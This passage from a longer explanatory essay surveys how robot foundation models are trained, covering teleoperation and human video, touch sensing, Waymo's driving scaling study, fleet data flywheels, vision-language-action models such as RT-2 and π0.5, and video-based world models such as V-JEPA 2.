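| Simulation | High to build, low per extra hour | As wide as the designers make it | Accurate friction and contact |
| Robots at work | Partly paid for by the work | Limited to jobs that robots can already do | Whatever robots cannot yet attempt |

Teleoperation data matches the robot best, but it costs more to collect as tasks and settings become more varied. *Pathways to Data Scaling Law of Robotics Foundation Model*, a robotics researcher's blog post from 2025, imagines a company with a thousand robots folding cloth at tables. If the company then wants robots that push wheelchairs outdoors, it has to set up its data collection again. Xu Danfei of the Georgia Institute of Technology told the Shanghai forum that teleoperation may also fail to capture human skills such as kneading dough, picking up thin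 sheets or opening a door with an elbow. His team has gathered about 20,000 hours of egocentric video since 2023. The makers of general models are collecting such material too. According to Vedder, OpenAI pretrained GPT-6 Astra on both egocentric and teleoperation data.

The *embodiment gap* limits what robots can learn from human video. It is the difference in body, sensors and controls between whoever produced the data and the robot using it, so a video of someone opening a jar cannot supply the motor commands a robot would need to open it.

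Even with a perfect record of the person's fingers, human data would still differ from robot data. A person may hold a mug by putting two fingers through the handle, whereas a gripper with two flat jaws has to pinch the rim. A person's arm gives way a little when it meets a table, but a stiff robot arm on the same path may press down hard. A camera on a person's head also turns as the person looks around, while many robots have fixed cameras or cameras on their wrists.

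The gap also exists between robots, so a company that upgrades its hardware makes its old recordings less useful. Levine told Heater that this has caused less trouble than he expected. Physical Intelligence's model always outputs a list of about 38 numbers, enough for the most complicated robot it has controlled, and fills the unused places with zeros for simpler ones. Its input doesn't specify which robot it is controlling, and it infers this from the camera images. This is encouraging for transfer among robot arms with similar grippers, but going from a human hand to a gripper is a larger change.

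Simulation avoids the embodiment gap, because the simulated robot can have the real one's body, but it adds other errors. Goldberg writes that simulated data works well for flying drones and walking robots but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. *Pathways to Data Scaling Law of Robotics Foundation Model* predicted that research would solve most of this problem within a year, but Goldberg still called it a grand challenge that August.

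Levine argues in an essay that grippers, simulators and human video can supplement robot data but cannot replace it. He reasons that a more capable model is better at telling the substitute from real robot data, so less of what it learns from the substitute carries over. Hiding the difference requires limiting what the model can notice. One reader objected that simulators might improve faster than models learn to spot them, which is possible. Another complained that real robot data is obviously best, and that the useful question is how much of it a robot needs.

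### Touch

A camera usually cannot see where a fingertip presses on an object, because the finger covers the spot. In September 2025, the veteran roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that the companies building humanoid robots are therefore collecting the wrong data. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he says investors have asked him why he doesn't build humanoids.

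He says the successes in speech, images and text all built on older technology for recording a signal so that people elsewhere could use it, such as telephone compression, cameras and writing. That technology had already settled which parts of the signal mattered. People have never developed a way to record touch, send it and play it back, so nobody knows what touch data a learning system should receive. Yet the hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, some 1,000 of them at each fingertip. He singles out Figure and Tesla, which had announced that they would train their humanoid robots largely on video of people at work.

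Brooks's most vivid evidence is a pair of films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles, drops a match and takes about four times as long. The films are good evidence that touch makes fine work faster, but she still lit the match, using her eyes and the forces she could feel in the rest of her hand. She had also learned the skill with her sense of touch intact, so the films cannot show whether a learner without touch would acquire it.

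Levine told Patel that factory robots need great precision because they repeat fixed motions, while a robot that can see and correct its errors can use much cheaper parts. The arms his company uses cost about $3,000 each, compared with $400,000 for the research robot he used in 2014. Levine's argument about precision answers Brooks only in part, because a camera can show that an arm has stopped two centimetres short but cannot show that a grip is loosening until the object moves. Levine himself called touch a key reason for human dexterity in *Giving robots a sense of touch*, a Robohub article from when he was an assistant professor.

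Some practical evidence also supports Levine. Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson proposed fifteen everyday tasks as a challenge for humanoid robots, including making a peanut butter sandwich and washing a frying pan, and Brooks endorsed the list. Levine told Heater that Physical Intelligence's existing model could do almost all of them after the company had collected a little specialised data. He describes the model as working from camera images. So Brooks's claim looks too strong for household jobs like these, but it may still hold for lighting matches or fitting small parts together.

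Data that includes touch is also beginning to appear. Brooks describes a device from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that holds a robot hand with touch sensors about ten centimetres from the wearer's own, so that both move together. Genesis AI, another company at the Shanghai forum, records people wearing gloves that sense touch. If fine work turns out to need touch data, most of the hours companies have already recorded will help with it less than we would expect from their number.

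### Driving, where the logs exist

Cars are the one kind of robot with plentiful records of skilled work. Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, used 447,000 hours (51 years) of human driving, covering 5.6 million miles. Their study shows what happens when a physical task has far more data than robot arms had in 2025.

Their model receives the shape of the road, the state of the traffic lights, and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians over the past five seconds, but no camera images. It predicts how eight of these road users, including Waymo's own car, will move over the next 11 seconds, and the label is how they actually moved.

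The team trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million weights, using seven different amounts of computation. The prediction error followed the formula

L(C) = a × C^b + L∞

where C is the computation used in training, a and b are fitted constants with b below zero, and L∞ is the error that remains however large C grows. The best model size grew as C^0.63 and the best number of training examples as C^0.44. With ten times the computation, the model should therefore be about 4.3 times as large and see about 2.8 times as many examples.

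For the same training computation, the best size for a driving model was about 50 times smaller than for a language model, so the driving model needed far more data for its size. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that much driving data is dull because cars mostly go straight, and that driving relies less than language on stored knowledge. If the same holds for robot arms, estimating their data needs from a language model's token count would give too low a figure. The study also cites earlier work on 30,000 hours of driving, in which adding rare situations brought large gains.

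The protein studies showed that better prediction does not always improve performance on a task. To check whether it improved driving, the Waymo team fine-tuned the models to follow a route and had them drive in 30-second simulations. A run failed if the car caused a collision or travelled much more or less distance than the human driver had. The number of failures fell steadily as pretraining computation increased. The evidence is limited to simulated traffic and a fairly narrow range of computation, but it tests the link between prediction and performance, which is what robot makers most need to check.

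The team also tested whether a model can learn to drive by watching others. They trained models only on the movements of other road users, then tested how well they predicted the movements of Waymo's own car. The models did reasonably well and improved with scale in much the same way. Ten miles of logs without the car's own movements were as useful as two to three miles of logs with them.

This is a favourable case for learning by observation. Most of the other road users were vehicles that steer and brake much as Waymo's car does, so the embodiment gap was small. Waymo's sensors had also measured their positions in three dimensions, which web video does not provide, and the test scored prediction, not driving. Driving also mostly means avoiding contact with objects, whereas robot arms have to touch them. Data on other people's driving is therefore probably more useful to a car than video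 of people cooking is to a robot arm.

### Robots that collect their own data

Levine told Patel that the important question is how much data a company needs before its robots can do useful work, rather than how much it needs in total, because the robots will then collect more data as they work. He calls this a flywheel. He told Heater that with a million robots in use, the problem would be deciding how much of the data to throw away.

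Large fleets of robots could collect enough data, at least in volume. A million robots would reach Yao's 100 million hours after 100 hours each. AgiBot alone had built 15,000 robots by the end of June 2026, and if all of them recorded around the clock, they would reach that total in about nine months. Ambi's machines have already gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million parcels.

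Collecting a lot of data is easier than collecting useful data, however. As Levine's welding example suggests, very repetitive work may teach a model little. He thinks the ideal job is one that a robot does fairly well but still sometimes gets wrong, in ways that are hard to foresee. But customers want robots that rarely fail. AgiBot reported that its robots completed nearly 65,000 operations on an electronics line over six days with a success rate of 99.99 per cent. At that rate they failed about six times, so they had almost no mistakes to learn from.

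For Levine's plan to work, robots also have to learn from their own attempts. Most systems still learn from human demonstrations, as Levine notes in *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, the summary of a 2026 talk. If a person has to take the controls to correct every mistake, the cost of data will keep rising with the number of robots. Levine describes a cheaper kind of correction, which became possible once his company's models had basic motor skills. A person says what the robot should have decided to do, such as picking up the towel instead of the plate, or writes it down afterwards while watching the video.

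Patel objected that chatbots already have huge numbers of users, yet there is no obvious flywheel in which use makes them better. Levine replied that companies do use what they see in deployment to improve their chatbots, with people involved in the process, and that physical mistakes are easier to notice. Anyone can see that a T-shirt is badly folded, but someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out. He also thinks household work is a more forgiving place to start than driving, because a robot can break a plate and try again.

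What a robot learns in one job must also help with the next, and the evidence for this comes mainly from specialised machines. Goldberg reports that Ambi moved from sorting parcels to stacking them, and Waymo from driving on city streets to merging on highways, each using data from its working robots. Neither company started with a general model. Both combined learned components with conventional engineering, and Waymo (2026) still rejects using a single network to turn camera images directly into steering. Goldberg expects general-purpose robots to come eventually, but recommends combining learning with conventional engineering to get machines into paid work sooner.

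Levine wants to start with a general model instead. His company's deployments are still small. When he spoke to Heater in May 2026, they included a robot that assembled boxes at a nearby chocolate factory and one that made coffee in the office. He called them experiments and said the company should increase its data about tenfold at a time, because collecting too much too early could mean recording the wrong things.

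## Robots built on web image-and-text models

Physical Intelligence's general models start from a vision-language model, which has learned from the web to answer questions about pictures. Developers turn it into a *vision-language-action model* by extending it to output robot movements and fine-tuning it on recordings of robots at work. They hope the model has already learned from the web what a colander looks like and where people keep one, so that it only has to learn movement from the scarce recordings.

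### Getting movements out of a language model

The simplest method is to write movements as text. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) did this at Google DeepMind in *RT-2*, using two of Google's vision-language models, PaLI-X and PaLM-E. They divided the range of each part of a robot arm's movement into 256 steps, so that eight whole numbers describe what the arm should do next. In "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255", the first number indicates whether to stop, the next three how far to shift the gripper in each direction, the next three how far to rotate it, and the last how far to open it. Each training example pairs a camera image and a question, such as what the robot should do to pick up a can, with the eight numbers as the answer. The model learns to predict these numbers as it learned to predict words, and needs no new weights.

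Producing numbers one at a time is slow. The largest RT-2, with 55 billion weights, ran on remote computers and could send the robot only one to three commands a second. Physical Intelligence's π0-FAST compresses movements into fewer tokens but still takes about three-quarters of a second to compute one second of movement. Many newer models therefore add an *action expert*, a smaller network that takes the vision-language model's internal numbers as input and produces a stretch of movement at once. The company's π0.5 model has an expert with 300 million weights, compared with 2 billion for the vision-language model, and the expert outputs 50 commands at a time.

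The expert learns by *flow matching*. For each recorded movement a, the training program draws a random number ω and a fraction τ between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

x = τ × a + (1 − τ) × ω

The expert receives x and τ and has to predict ω − a. Suppose the recorded movement a is 2 centimetres, the noise ω is −1 and τ is 0.25. Then x is −0.25 and the correct prediction is −3. With that prediction, the expert can recover the recorded movement from x, because −0.25 − 0.75 × (−3) = 2. When the robot is working, the expert starts from pure noise and turns it into a movement in ten small steps.

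Developers also have to decide whether to fine-tune on robot recordings alone or keep some web images and text in the mixture so that the model doesn't lose what it learned from them. Brohan and colleagues kept the web data, and robot recordings made up about half of the mixture for PaLI-X and two-thirds for PaLM-E.

### What RT-2 gained from the web

Brohan and colleagues' earlier model, RT-1, had 35 million weights and was not pretrained on images and text together. RT-1 and RT-2 learned from the same recordings, which the team had collected with 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen. The team ran about 6,000 trials to compare RT-2 with RT-1 and three other systems. On tasks from the recordings, RT-1 succeeded 92 per cent of the time, and the two versions of RT-2 succeeded 91 and 93 per cent of the time. When the objects, backgrounds or rooms were new, RT-1's success rate fell to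 32 per cent, while both versions of RT-2 averaged 62 per cent.

Web pretraining thus made no visible difference on familiar tasks and nearly doubled success on unfamiliar ones. But the models also differed greatly in size, so to isolate the effect of pretraining, the team trained a five-billion-weight RT-2 in three ways. It succeeded in 9 per cent of the unfamiliar tests when trained from scratch, 42 per cent when pretrained and then fine-tuned on robot recordings alone, and 44 per cent when web data was kept in the fine-tuning mixture. Keeping the web data helped more at 55 billion weights, where it raised success from 52 to about 62 per cent.

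Using the 9 per cent as a baseline exaggerates the benefit of pretraining. RT-1, less than a hundredth of the size, reached 32 per cent with the same recordings, so a network with five billion weights was probably far too big to train on them from scratch. ResNet-50 had a milder form of this problem with 5,000 eye photographs. RT-1 is a fairer baseline, though its design is also different.

A second set of tests used instructions that depended on knowledge missing from the recordings, such as moving a banana near the sum of two plus one, or a drink can to a picture of Taylor Swift. RT-1 succeeded 17 per cent of the time, the PaLI-X version of RT-2 60 per cent and the PaLM-E version 40 per cent. The PaLI-X version, whose pretraining was mostly visual, did much better than the PaLM-E version with symbols, at 82 against 36 per cent. The smaller PaLM-E version did better with arithmetic, at 35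 against 25 per cent, which the team attributes to its different pretraining mixture. Such differences would be expected if the robot inherits what its web model has learned.

The team also fine-tuned a version of RT-2 to write a short plan before moving. It chose a rock when asked for something to use as a hammer, and an energy drink for a tired person. The web data helped the robot decide which object to take, while the recordings had taught it how to reach and grip. Hammering with the rock would have been much harder, since the team lists tool use among RT-2's weaknesses.

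Brohan and colleagues expected knowledge of nouns and relations between objects to transfer from the web, but not new motions, and they found that the robot gained none. It was also bad at wiping with a towel, folding one, and picking things up by the handle. In a test that involved pushing objects around a table, it moved to the correct object but could not control it. For example, a pen rolled off the table, and the robot pushed a banana at a point far from its centre of mass. The team attributes these limits to the robot recordings, which covered only a few basic skills such as picking things up, knocking them over and opening drawers.

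### Household chores in unfamiliar homes

RT-2 learned its skills in one office kitchen. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model of this type could do chores in homes it had never seen, using wheeled robots with two arms. They had about 400 hours of recordings from such robots, made in about 100 homes, which supplied 2.4 per cent of the examples in the first stage of training. The other examples came from robot arms fixed in place in other homes, several kinds of laboratory robot, and web data such as captions, questions about pictures and the positions of objects. People also labelled the steps in the robot recordings, and the model learned from these labels to write out a step, such as "pick up the plate", before it produces the movements.

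In three real homes that were not in the training data, the robots put dishes in the sink, laundry in a basket and objects in drawers. The team scored each trial by the steps completed, with one point for picking up a dish and another for putting it in the sink. The team reports consistent success over ten trials per task. The robots had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away.

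The team also varied the number of homes in the wheeled-robot recordings from 3 to 104, while keeping the number of distinct training examples the same. The model generally performed better in mock homes when it had trained on recordings from more homes. With 104, it did about as well as a model trained on recordings from the test homes, so variety could replace data from the place where the robot would work. This also required the other data sources. Models trained only on wheeled-robot recordings did much worse, even when those recordings came from the test homes.

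Black and colleagues then left out one source at a time. The model did significantly worse on the household chores without the fixed-arm data or without the laboratory-robot data. Leaving out the web data made no significant difference to the chores overall, but it made the model significantly worse at choosing the next step and at following instructions about kinds of object missing from the robot recordings, such as a funnel or safety goggles. Web knowledge alone was not enough for choosing the next step, since GPT-4, prompted without any robot training, was the worst planner they tried.

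This experiment measures only the benefit of continuing to train on web data, not the full benefit of web pretraining. The version without web data still started from PaliGemma, a Google model already trained on web images and text. The team also ran only 40 trials of the chores for each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

### Keeping the web knowledge during robot training

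If continued web training helps, robot training may be eroding what the model had learned. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence found that it does and traced the damage to the action expert. Training corrects a network's weights by working backwards from its errors. The expert starts with random weights, so its early corrections carry little useful information, but in the usual design they also change the vision-language model connected to it. The robot then tends to act on what it sees and ignore what it was told. When told to put a spoon in the bin, a robot running the company's earlier π0 model picked up a piece of rubbish instead.

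A robot scored as low as 0 per cent when researchers froze its vision-language model and trained only the expert. The model had never trained on robot data, and its internal representations don't contain enough of the information needed to control an arm.

*Knowledge insulation* trains the vision-language model and the action expert at the same time but corrects them separately. The vision-language model learns to predict movements written as tokens, much as RT-2 did, and continues to answer ordinary questions about web pictures. The action expert reads the model's internal activations and learns by flow matching, but its corrections are blocked from reaching the vision-language model. On the robot, only the expert produces movements, so the robot doesn't have to wait for the model to generate tokens, which is slow.

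This method did best in the team's real-world tests. π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to clear a table about as well, and π0-FAST followed instructions well but took twice as long to finish. The lead was less clear on DROID, a test with an open dataset, where the insulated model scored 0.55 against 0.49 for π0 and 0.45 for π0-FAST, each with a margin of error of 0.09. Insulation adds about 20 per cent to the computation for each training step, but the faster learning more than makes up for it.

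Keeping web data in the mixture protected much of the model's ability to follow instructions even without the block, so either measure helps on its own, but neither fixes the problem completely. Driess and colleagues say the robot still sometimes ignores instructions, probably because of patterns in the recordings. For example, if every recording of a messy counter shows someone clearing it, the model can learn to clear messy counters regardless of the instruction.

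The company's later π0.6 model uses insulation in a single stage of fine-tuning, according to *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026). In late 2025 the company released π*0.6, which also learns from the experience of robots in use. Tobi Springenberg, one of its researchers, said in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that the models now have up to seven billion weights and train mostly on the company's own robot data, with a little web data. He expects this emphasis on data to last, but wouldn't be surprised if the company replaced the underlying vision-language model within five or six years.

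### Does a better web model make a better robot?

Vision-language models have improved quickly, and robot builders would benefit if each improvement carried over to their machines. RT-2 gave some reason to expect this, because going from 5 to 55 billion weights raised success on unfamiliar tests from 44 to about 62 per cent. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *VLM4VLA* by varying only the vision-language model. They gave nine models the same robot data, training settings and small output network, which added less than 1 per cent to the weights.

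All three tests took place in simulation. The Calvin score is the average number of tasks a robot completes in a row, out of five, in a scene whose colours it has not seen. For SimplerEnv, the models train on recordings of real robots and then do four tasks in simulated scenes. Libero-10 has ten long tasks. The SimplerEnv and Libero-10 scores are success rates.

| Vision-language model | Weights (billions) | Calvin (out of 5) | SimplerEnv (%) | Libero-10 (%) |
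|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 | 3.10 | 60.4 | 55.0 |
| PaliGemma 1 | 2.9 | 3.51 | 55.3 | 44.2 |
| PaliGemma 2 | 3.0 | 3.41 | 57.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, small | 3.8 | 3.86 | 48.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, large | 8.3 | 4.06 | 46.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 2.1 | 4.14 | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 4.4 | 3.94 | 56.3 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 8.8 | 4.04 | 58.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 31.1 | 4.08 | 44.8 | 46.8 |

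The researchers, some of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen models, compared these scores with each model's results on general tests of image understanding. The correlation was 0.84 on Calvin, −0.36 on SimplerEnv and −0.19 on Libero-10. Even the high correlation on Calvin comes largely from the gap between the Qwen models and the other three. Within the Qwen family, the smallest model did best.

With only nine models, the two negative correlations are too weak to show that starting from a better web model hurts robot performance. The measure of general ability is also rough, because the team had to judge PaliGemma and Kosmos-2 on fewer tests and then lower their scores. Kosmos-2's lead on SimplerEnv comes largely from one task, stacking cubes, where it succeeded 29 per cent of the time and most of the other models never did. But if general ability mattered much for these tasks, the results should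 have shown it more clearly.

Pretraining itself still mattered a great deal. The large Qwen2.5-VL scored 4.06 on Calvin when it started from its web-trained weights and 1.77 when it started from random ones. The same change cut its success rate on SimplerEnv from 46.8 to 18.2 per cent. As with the five-billion-weight RT-2, the networks may have been too big to train from scratch on so little data. The results resemble those for proteins, where pretraining helped on most tasks but better pretraining often didn't help further.

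Two other studies give partial evidence on the same question. *VLA-Adapter* (2025) compared a base model of half a billion weights with models of seven billion and found so little benefit from size that it uses the small one by default. *VLA Foundry* (2026) reports better scores in simulation after switching to a stronger and larger base, Qwen3-VL 2B. The resulting robot model also beat the team's older one by more than 20 percentage points, but the older model had a different design, so the gap doesn't show how much the new base contributed.

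I would expect the choice of test to explain much of the disagreement with RT-2.

RT-2's tests included many unfamiliar objects and instructions about symbols or celebrities, so the model had to know what things were. The simulated tests mostly involve ordinary tasks with a modest set of objects, which even a weak vision-language model can probably recognise.

To find out what the web models lack, Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on questions meant to be useful to robots, such as pointing to a location or judging distances. The fine-tuned models answered those questions better, improving by about 20 per cent on pointing, but every robot model built from them scored slightly lower on Calvin than the one built from the original Qwen2.5-VL.

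Next, the researchers froze the image-processing part of the network during robot training. The small Qwen2.5-VL's Calvin score fell from 3.86 to 2.86, and PaliGemma 1's fell from 3.51 to 0.50. Freezing the numbers that represent individual words made almost no difference. They conclude that vision, not language, is the main bottleneck, but this comparison doesn't establish that, because the rest of the language model could still change.

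A further experiment gives better evidence about vision. The team trained Qwen3-VL 4B to predict robot movements from real photographs, then froze its image network for the usual robot training. Success on SimplerEnv rose from 27.6 to 45.7 per cent when the image network was trained during the first step, but only to 28.0 per cent when it was frozen then too. The photographs were real, so unfamiliarity with simulated images was not the whole problem. Web training had evidently left out visual details that matter for controlling an arm. This fits the finding that networks trained on captions are better at naming things than at locating them.

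### Nouns and verbs

A fair criticism of these models is that they have learned more about objects than about physical actions. A model may recognise a towel in any kitchen without having learned how to wring one out. In *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models*, Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues (2026) argue that the strongest results in robotics still depend on data that already pairs what a robot observed with its actions, a task label or a measure of success. Most physical behaviour in the world comes without this information. They see vision-language-action models as one layer of a larger system, which also needs ways to label ordinary video, translate human motion into robot motion, predict physical consequences and judge whether a task is going well.

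Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence gave Sequoia Capital the main argument for building robots on web models. He said that robots that learned everything from their own experience often failed when a situation required common sense. They would have had to experience everything in the world to acquire it, whereas a model trained on web data already has much of that knowledge. Levine makes a similar point with his example of a slippery-floor sign, whose meaning a robot shouldn't have to learn by falling over.

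The two sides disagree mainly about what holds robots back. The experiments support the critics on movement, since RT-2 learned no new motions from web data, and it was recordings from other robots that improved π0.5's performance on chores. They support the defenders on meaning, especially for unfamiliar objects. But the defenders' claim is about unusual situations, where evidence is harder to find. π0.5 was tested on ordinary tidying in new places, and the simulated tests also used ordinary tasks. In the closest example, RT-2 was told to pick up the bag that was about to fall off the table, and it chose the right one of two bags. But this was only a demonstration, and the instruction already mentioned the danger. A better test would put a hazard in the scene without mentioning it, then compare robots with and without web pretraining.

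A shop robot built on a web image-and-text model could probably find a torn parcel on a shelf of intact ones without any recordings of torn parcels. It would still need recordings to learn how to lift one without spilling the contents.

Levine accepts that watching is a poor substitute for doing, but thinks the two can reinforce each other. He suspects that models that already control robots will learn more from web data than models that don't. He told Patel that someone who watched sport for a year before learning they had to play tennis would have wasted much of the year, whereas someone who knew from the start would have known what to look for. π0.5 gives some support to his suspicion about robot models, since web data helped it during robot training.

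Photographs and captions contain very little about how things move. Brohan and colleagues suggested in 2023 that robots might learn new skills from videos of people. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) treats world-action models, which predict both future observations and movements, as a separate family.

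## Robots built on web video models

Unlike a photograph, a video can show a mug fall off a table and break. The web also holds an enormous amount of video, so it seems a natural source of training data for robots. Levine told Patel that the idea of building intelligent systems by predicting video is even older than the idea of doing so with text. Text still led to useful general models first. Levine said that by 2025 video generators could make impressive clips, but people could not get them to do much else.

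His explanation starts with a model that has to predict everything a camera records through a window, including clouds, water, cars and pedestrians. The model can improve by learning how people move in crowds or how ice particles behave in clouds, but there is so much to learn about the clouds that it may never learn about the people. A language model doesn't have this problem, because writers have already picked out what people care about.

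The way developers score forecasts can make this worse. Suppose a model forecasts images of 256 by 256 pixels, and training penalises every wrong pixel equally. A mug 20 pixels wide and 20 high covers 0.6 per cent of the image. Getting the wallpaper right therefore improves the model's score far more than getting the mug right, even if the mug is the only thing the robot has to pick up.

Levine had discussed the question in June 2025 in "Language Models in Plato's Cave", an essay in his newsletter *Learning and Control*. A reader, latentnumber (2025), quoted a passage from it on the forum Hacker News. Scientists tend to trust a simple theory that explains a lot, such as Hooke's law for springs. By the same reasoning, a simple algorithm that reproduces much of what the mind does might be the right model of the mind. Video is a problem for this argument because predicting the next frame is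 about as simple as predicting the next word. If the algorithm alone explained the success of language models, video models should have done as well.

Levine also told Patel the good news that a robot's job can determine which parts of a scene matter. He mentioned psychology experiments in which people miss things in plain view that are irrelevant to their goal, and he doubts that people would have such tunnel vision unless it were very useful. This is only an analogy, and he said that it would not solve everything. Like his tennis comparison, it favours teaching a model to control robots before or while it trains on web video, whereas most developers of video-based robots start with the video.

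### From a forecast to a movement

A video prediction model can forecast what a scene will look like next, but controlling a robot requires choosing which movement to make. Web video does not contain motor commands, so developers then train the model on robot recordings that pair each image with the position of the arm. From these, the model can learn which changes in the picture go with which movements.

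A robot's control program can use such a model to plan. The program proposes many movements, the model forecasts the result of each, and the program chooses the movement whose forecast comes closest to the goal. This method can learn from recordings of failed attempts as well as successful ones, because a recording of a dropped cup still shows what the movement did. Its drawback is that every step requires many forecasts.

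A *world-action model* produces the forecast and the robot's movement together, which is faster than searching for a movement. But it learns movements by imitation, as vision-language-action models do, so it needs recordings of the task being done successfully.

### V-JEPA 2: planning with 62 hours of robot video

Meta's V-JEPA 2 avoids the problem of the clouds by predicting a list of numbers for each patch of video instead of its pixels. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, hid parts of each video from a network. As in DINOv2, a second copy of the network acts as a teacher. It receives the whole video and produces the list for each patch, and the first network is trained to predict the lists for the hidden patches. These lists can keep predictable information, such as the path of a moving object, and leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every blade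 of grass. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as a shift from generating the future to learning which aspects of it are predictable and relevant.

The team trained on more than a million hours of internet video, most of it from YouTube, plus a million photographs. The largest network had a billion weights. To test what it had learned, they froze it and trained a small classifier on its features. On Something-Something v2, a test of actions that take several frames to recognise, it got 75.3 per cent right. Networks trained only on still images did much worse, with 49.9 per cent for SigLIP 2 and 50.7 for DINOv2. On ImageNet, where one picture is enough, SigLIP 2 got 88.0 per cent and the team's network got 84.6.

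Part of the lead on actions may come from the choice of videos. The pretraining set included clips from Something-Something v2, though not the test clips, and the team chose YouTube scenes partly for their resemblance to it. Choosing scenes this way, instead of using the unfiltered YouTube collection, raised the average over six recognition tests by 1.4 points. Increasing the number of videos from 2 million to 22 million raised it by 1.0 point, and enlarging the model from 300 million to a billion weights raised it by 1.5.

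For the robot stage, Assran and colleagues froze the video network and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, with 300 million weights on its features. They used less than 62 hours of video from DROID, a set of recordings of people remotely controlling a Franka arm, a common research robot. The predictor takes the current image's features, the gripper's position and a movement, and predicts the features of the next image. Each movement is described by seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for how far it opens or closes. Training required no labels for the tasks or for which attempts succeeded.

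To control the arm, a person supplies a photograph of the goal, such as the cup in its new place. The program then looks for the movement *a* that makes this distance smallest:

E(a) = |P(a, s, z) − z_g|

Here z and z_g are the features of the current image and the goal image, s is the gripper's position, and P is the predictor's forecast. The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. Suppose the lists had only two entries (they have about 360,000) and the goal was (4, 1). If one movement leads to (2, 1) and another to (4, 2), their distances are 2 and 1, so the second movement is better. The program starts with 800 random movements, keeps the best, draws new ones similar to those, and repeats this ten times. The arm makes the resulting movement, the camera takes a new image, and the search begins again.

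The robot looks again after every movement, which makes up for much of the inaccuracy in its forecasts. In one example, the right movement was about 10 centimetres to one side, and the forecasts pointed to one of about 5 centimetres. The direction was correct, so the arm could get closer and try again. In all three tests of reaching for a position, the arm came within 4 centimetres of the target.

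The team ran the robot in two laboratories that do not appear in DROID, and collected no data there. For comparison they used Octo, a vision-language-action model pretrained on over a million robot recordings, which they fine-tuned on all of DROID. The table averages the two laboratories, with ten trials in each:

| Task | Octo (%) | V-JEPA 2-AC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
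| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 |
| Move while holding a cup | 15 | 75 |
| Move while holding a box | 70 | 75 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15 | 80 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10 | 65 |

Octo had seen far more robot data, so the result is a good sign for video pretraining. But the two systems differ in almost everything else, including how they choose movements, and neither is a version of the other trained from scratch. The result with the frozen network is better evidence. When Driess and colleagues froze a vision-language model and trained only the part that produces movements, success fell as low as 0 per cent. Here a frozen network was enough for simple handling, which suggests that a model learns more of what an arm needs from web video than from captions. The tasks were easier, though, and the pretraining set included some first-person video of people handling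 objects.

"Zero-shot" also needs some qualification. The robot was the same type as the one in the recordings. The network has to infer the arm's "left" and "forward" from the picture, often with the robot's base out of view, so the team tried several camera positions by hand until one worked. For picking and placing, they supplied three photographs, which showed the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. Without these intermediate goals, the program would have had to plan much further ahead, which lets forecasting errors accumulate and makes the number of possible movement sequences grow exponentially. Photographing each step in advance would be impractical for a shop that wanted a robot to pack parcels.

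V-JEPA 2-AC was also slow, taking 16 seconds to plan each movement, or nearly five minutes for a pick-and-place run of 18 movements. The team also tried planning with Nvidia's Cosmos, a video generator with seven billion weights that had trained on 20 million hours of video, about twenty times as much as V-JEPA 2 had. After fine-tuning on DROID, Cosmos needed four minutes for each movement. In the one laboratory where the team compared the two, V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded at pick-and-place 80 per cent of the time with a cup and 50 per cent with a box, while Cosmos never succeeded with either.

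This fits Levine's account, since Cosmos has to generate the whole picture, including the wallpaper. But it is not a clean test, because Cosmos was so slow that the team used it to evaluate only a tenth as many movements in each round.

Forecasting has become much faster since then. *DreamDojo*, a 2026 paper, presents a model pretrained on 44,000 hours of first-person video and then trained on a small amount of data from the target robot. A faster version produces almost 11 frames a second. The pretraining video contained no motor commands, so the model used stand-ins that it inferred from the video.

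### World-action models in 2026

In November 2026, Runway, a company best known for generating video, released the weights of *Praxis-1*, a world-action model that applies the company's video pretraining to robot control. O'Shei (2026) writes in *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics* that the model predicts upcoming video frames and the robot's joint commands together. Runway argues that web video can replace expensive robot recordings during pretraining. Its partners have adapted the model to a legged humanoid, an industrial arm and a two-armed packing station.

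Praxis-1 succeeded in 46.2 per cent of 1,200 attempts on RoboLab-120, a benchmark from Nvidia, ahead of other open models such as Cosmos 3 Nano. With so many attempts, chance moves the score by only about 1.4 points either way. But the benchmark compares finished models, so the result is weak evidence of the value of the video pretraining.

After thirty minutes of examples, a robot from Noble Machines cleared a disordered pile of planks in six of ten attempts. Thirty minutes is very little training data, but with only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly nine-tenths. Showing that the web video helped would also require training the same network on the same examples without pretraining it on web video.

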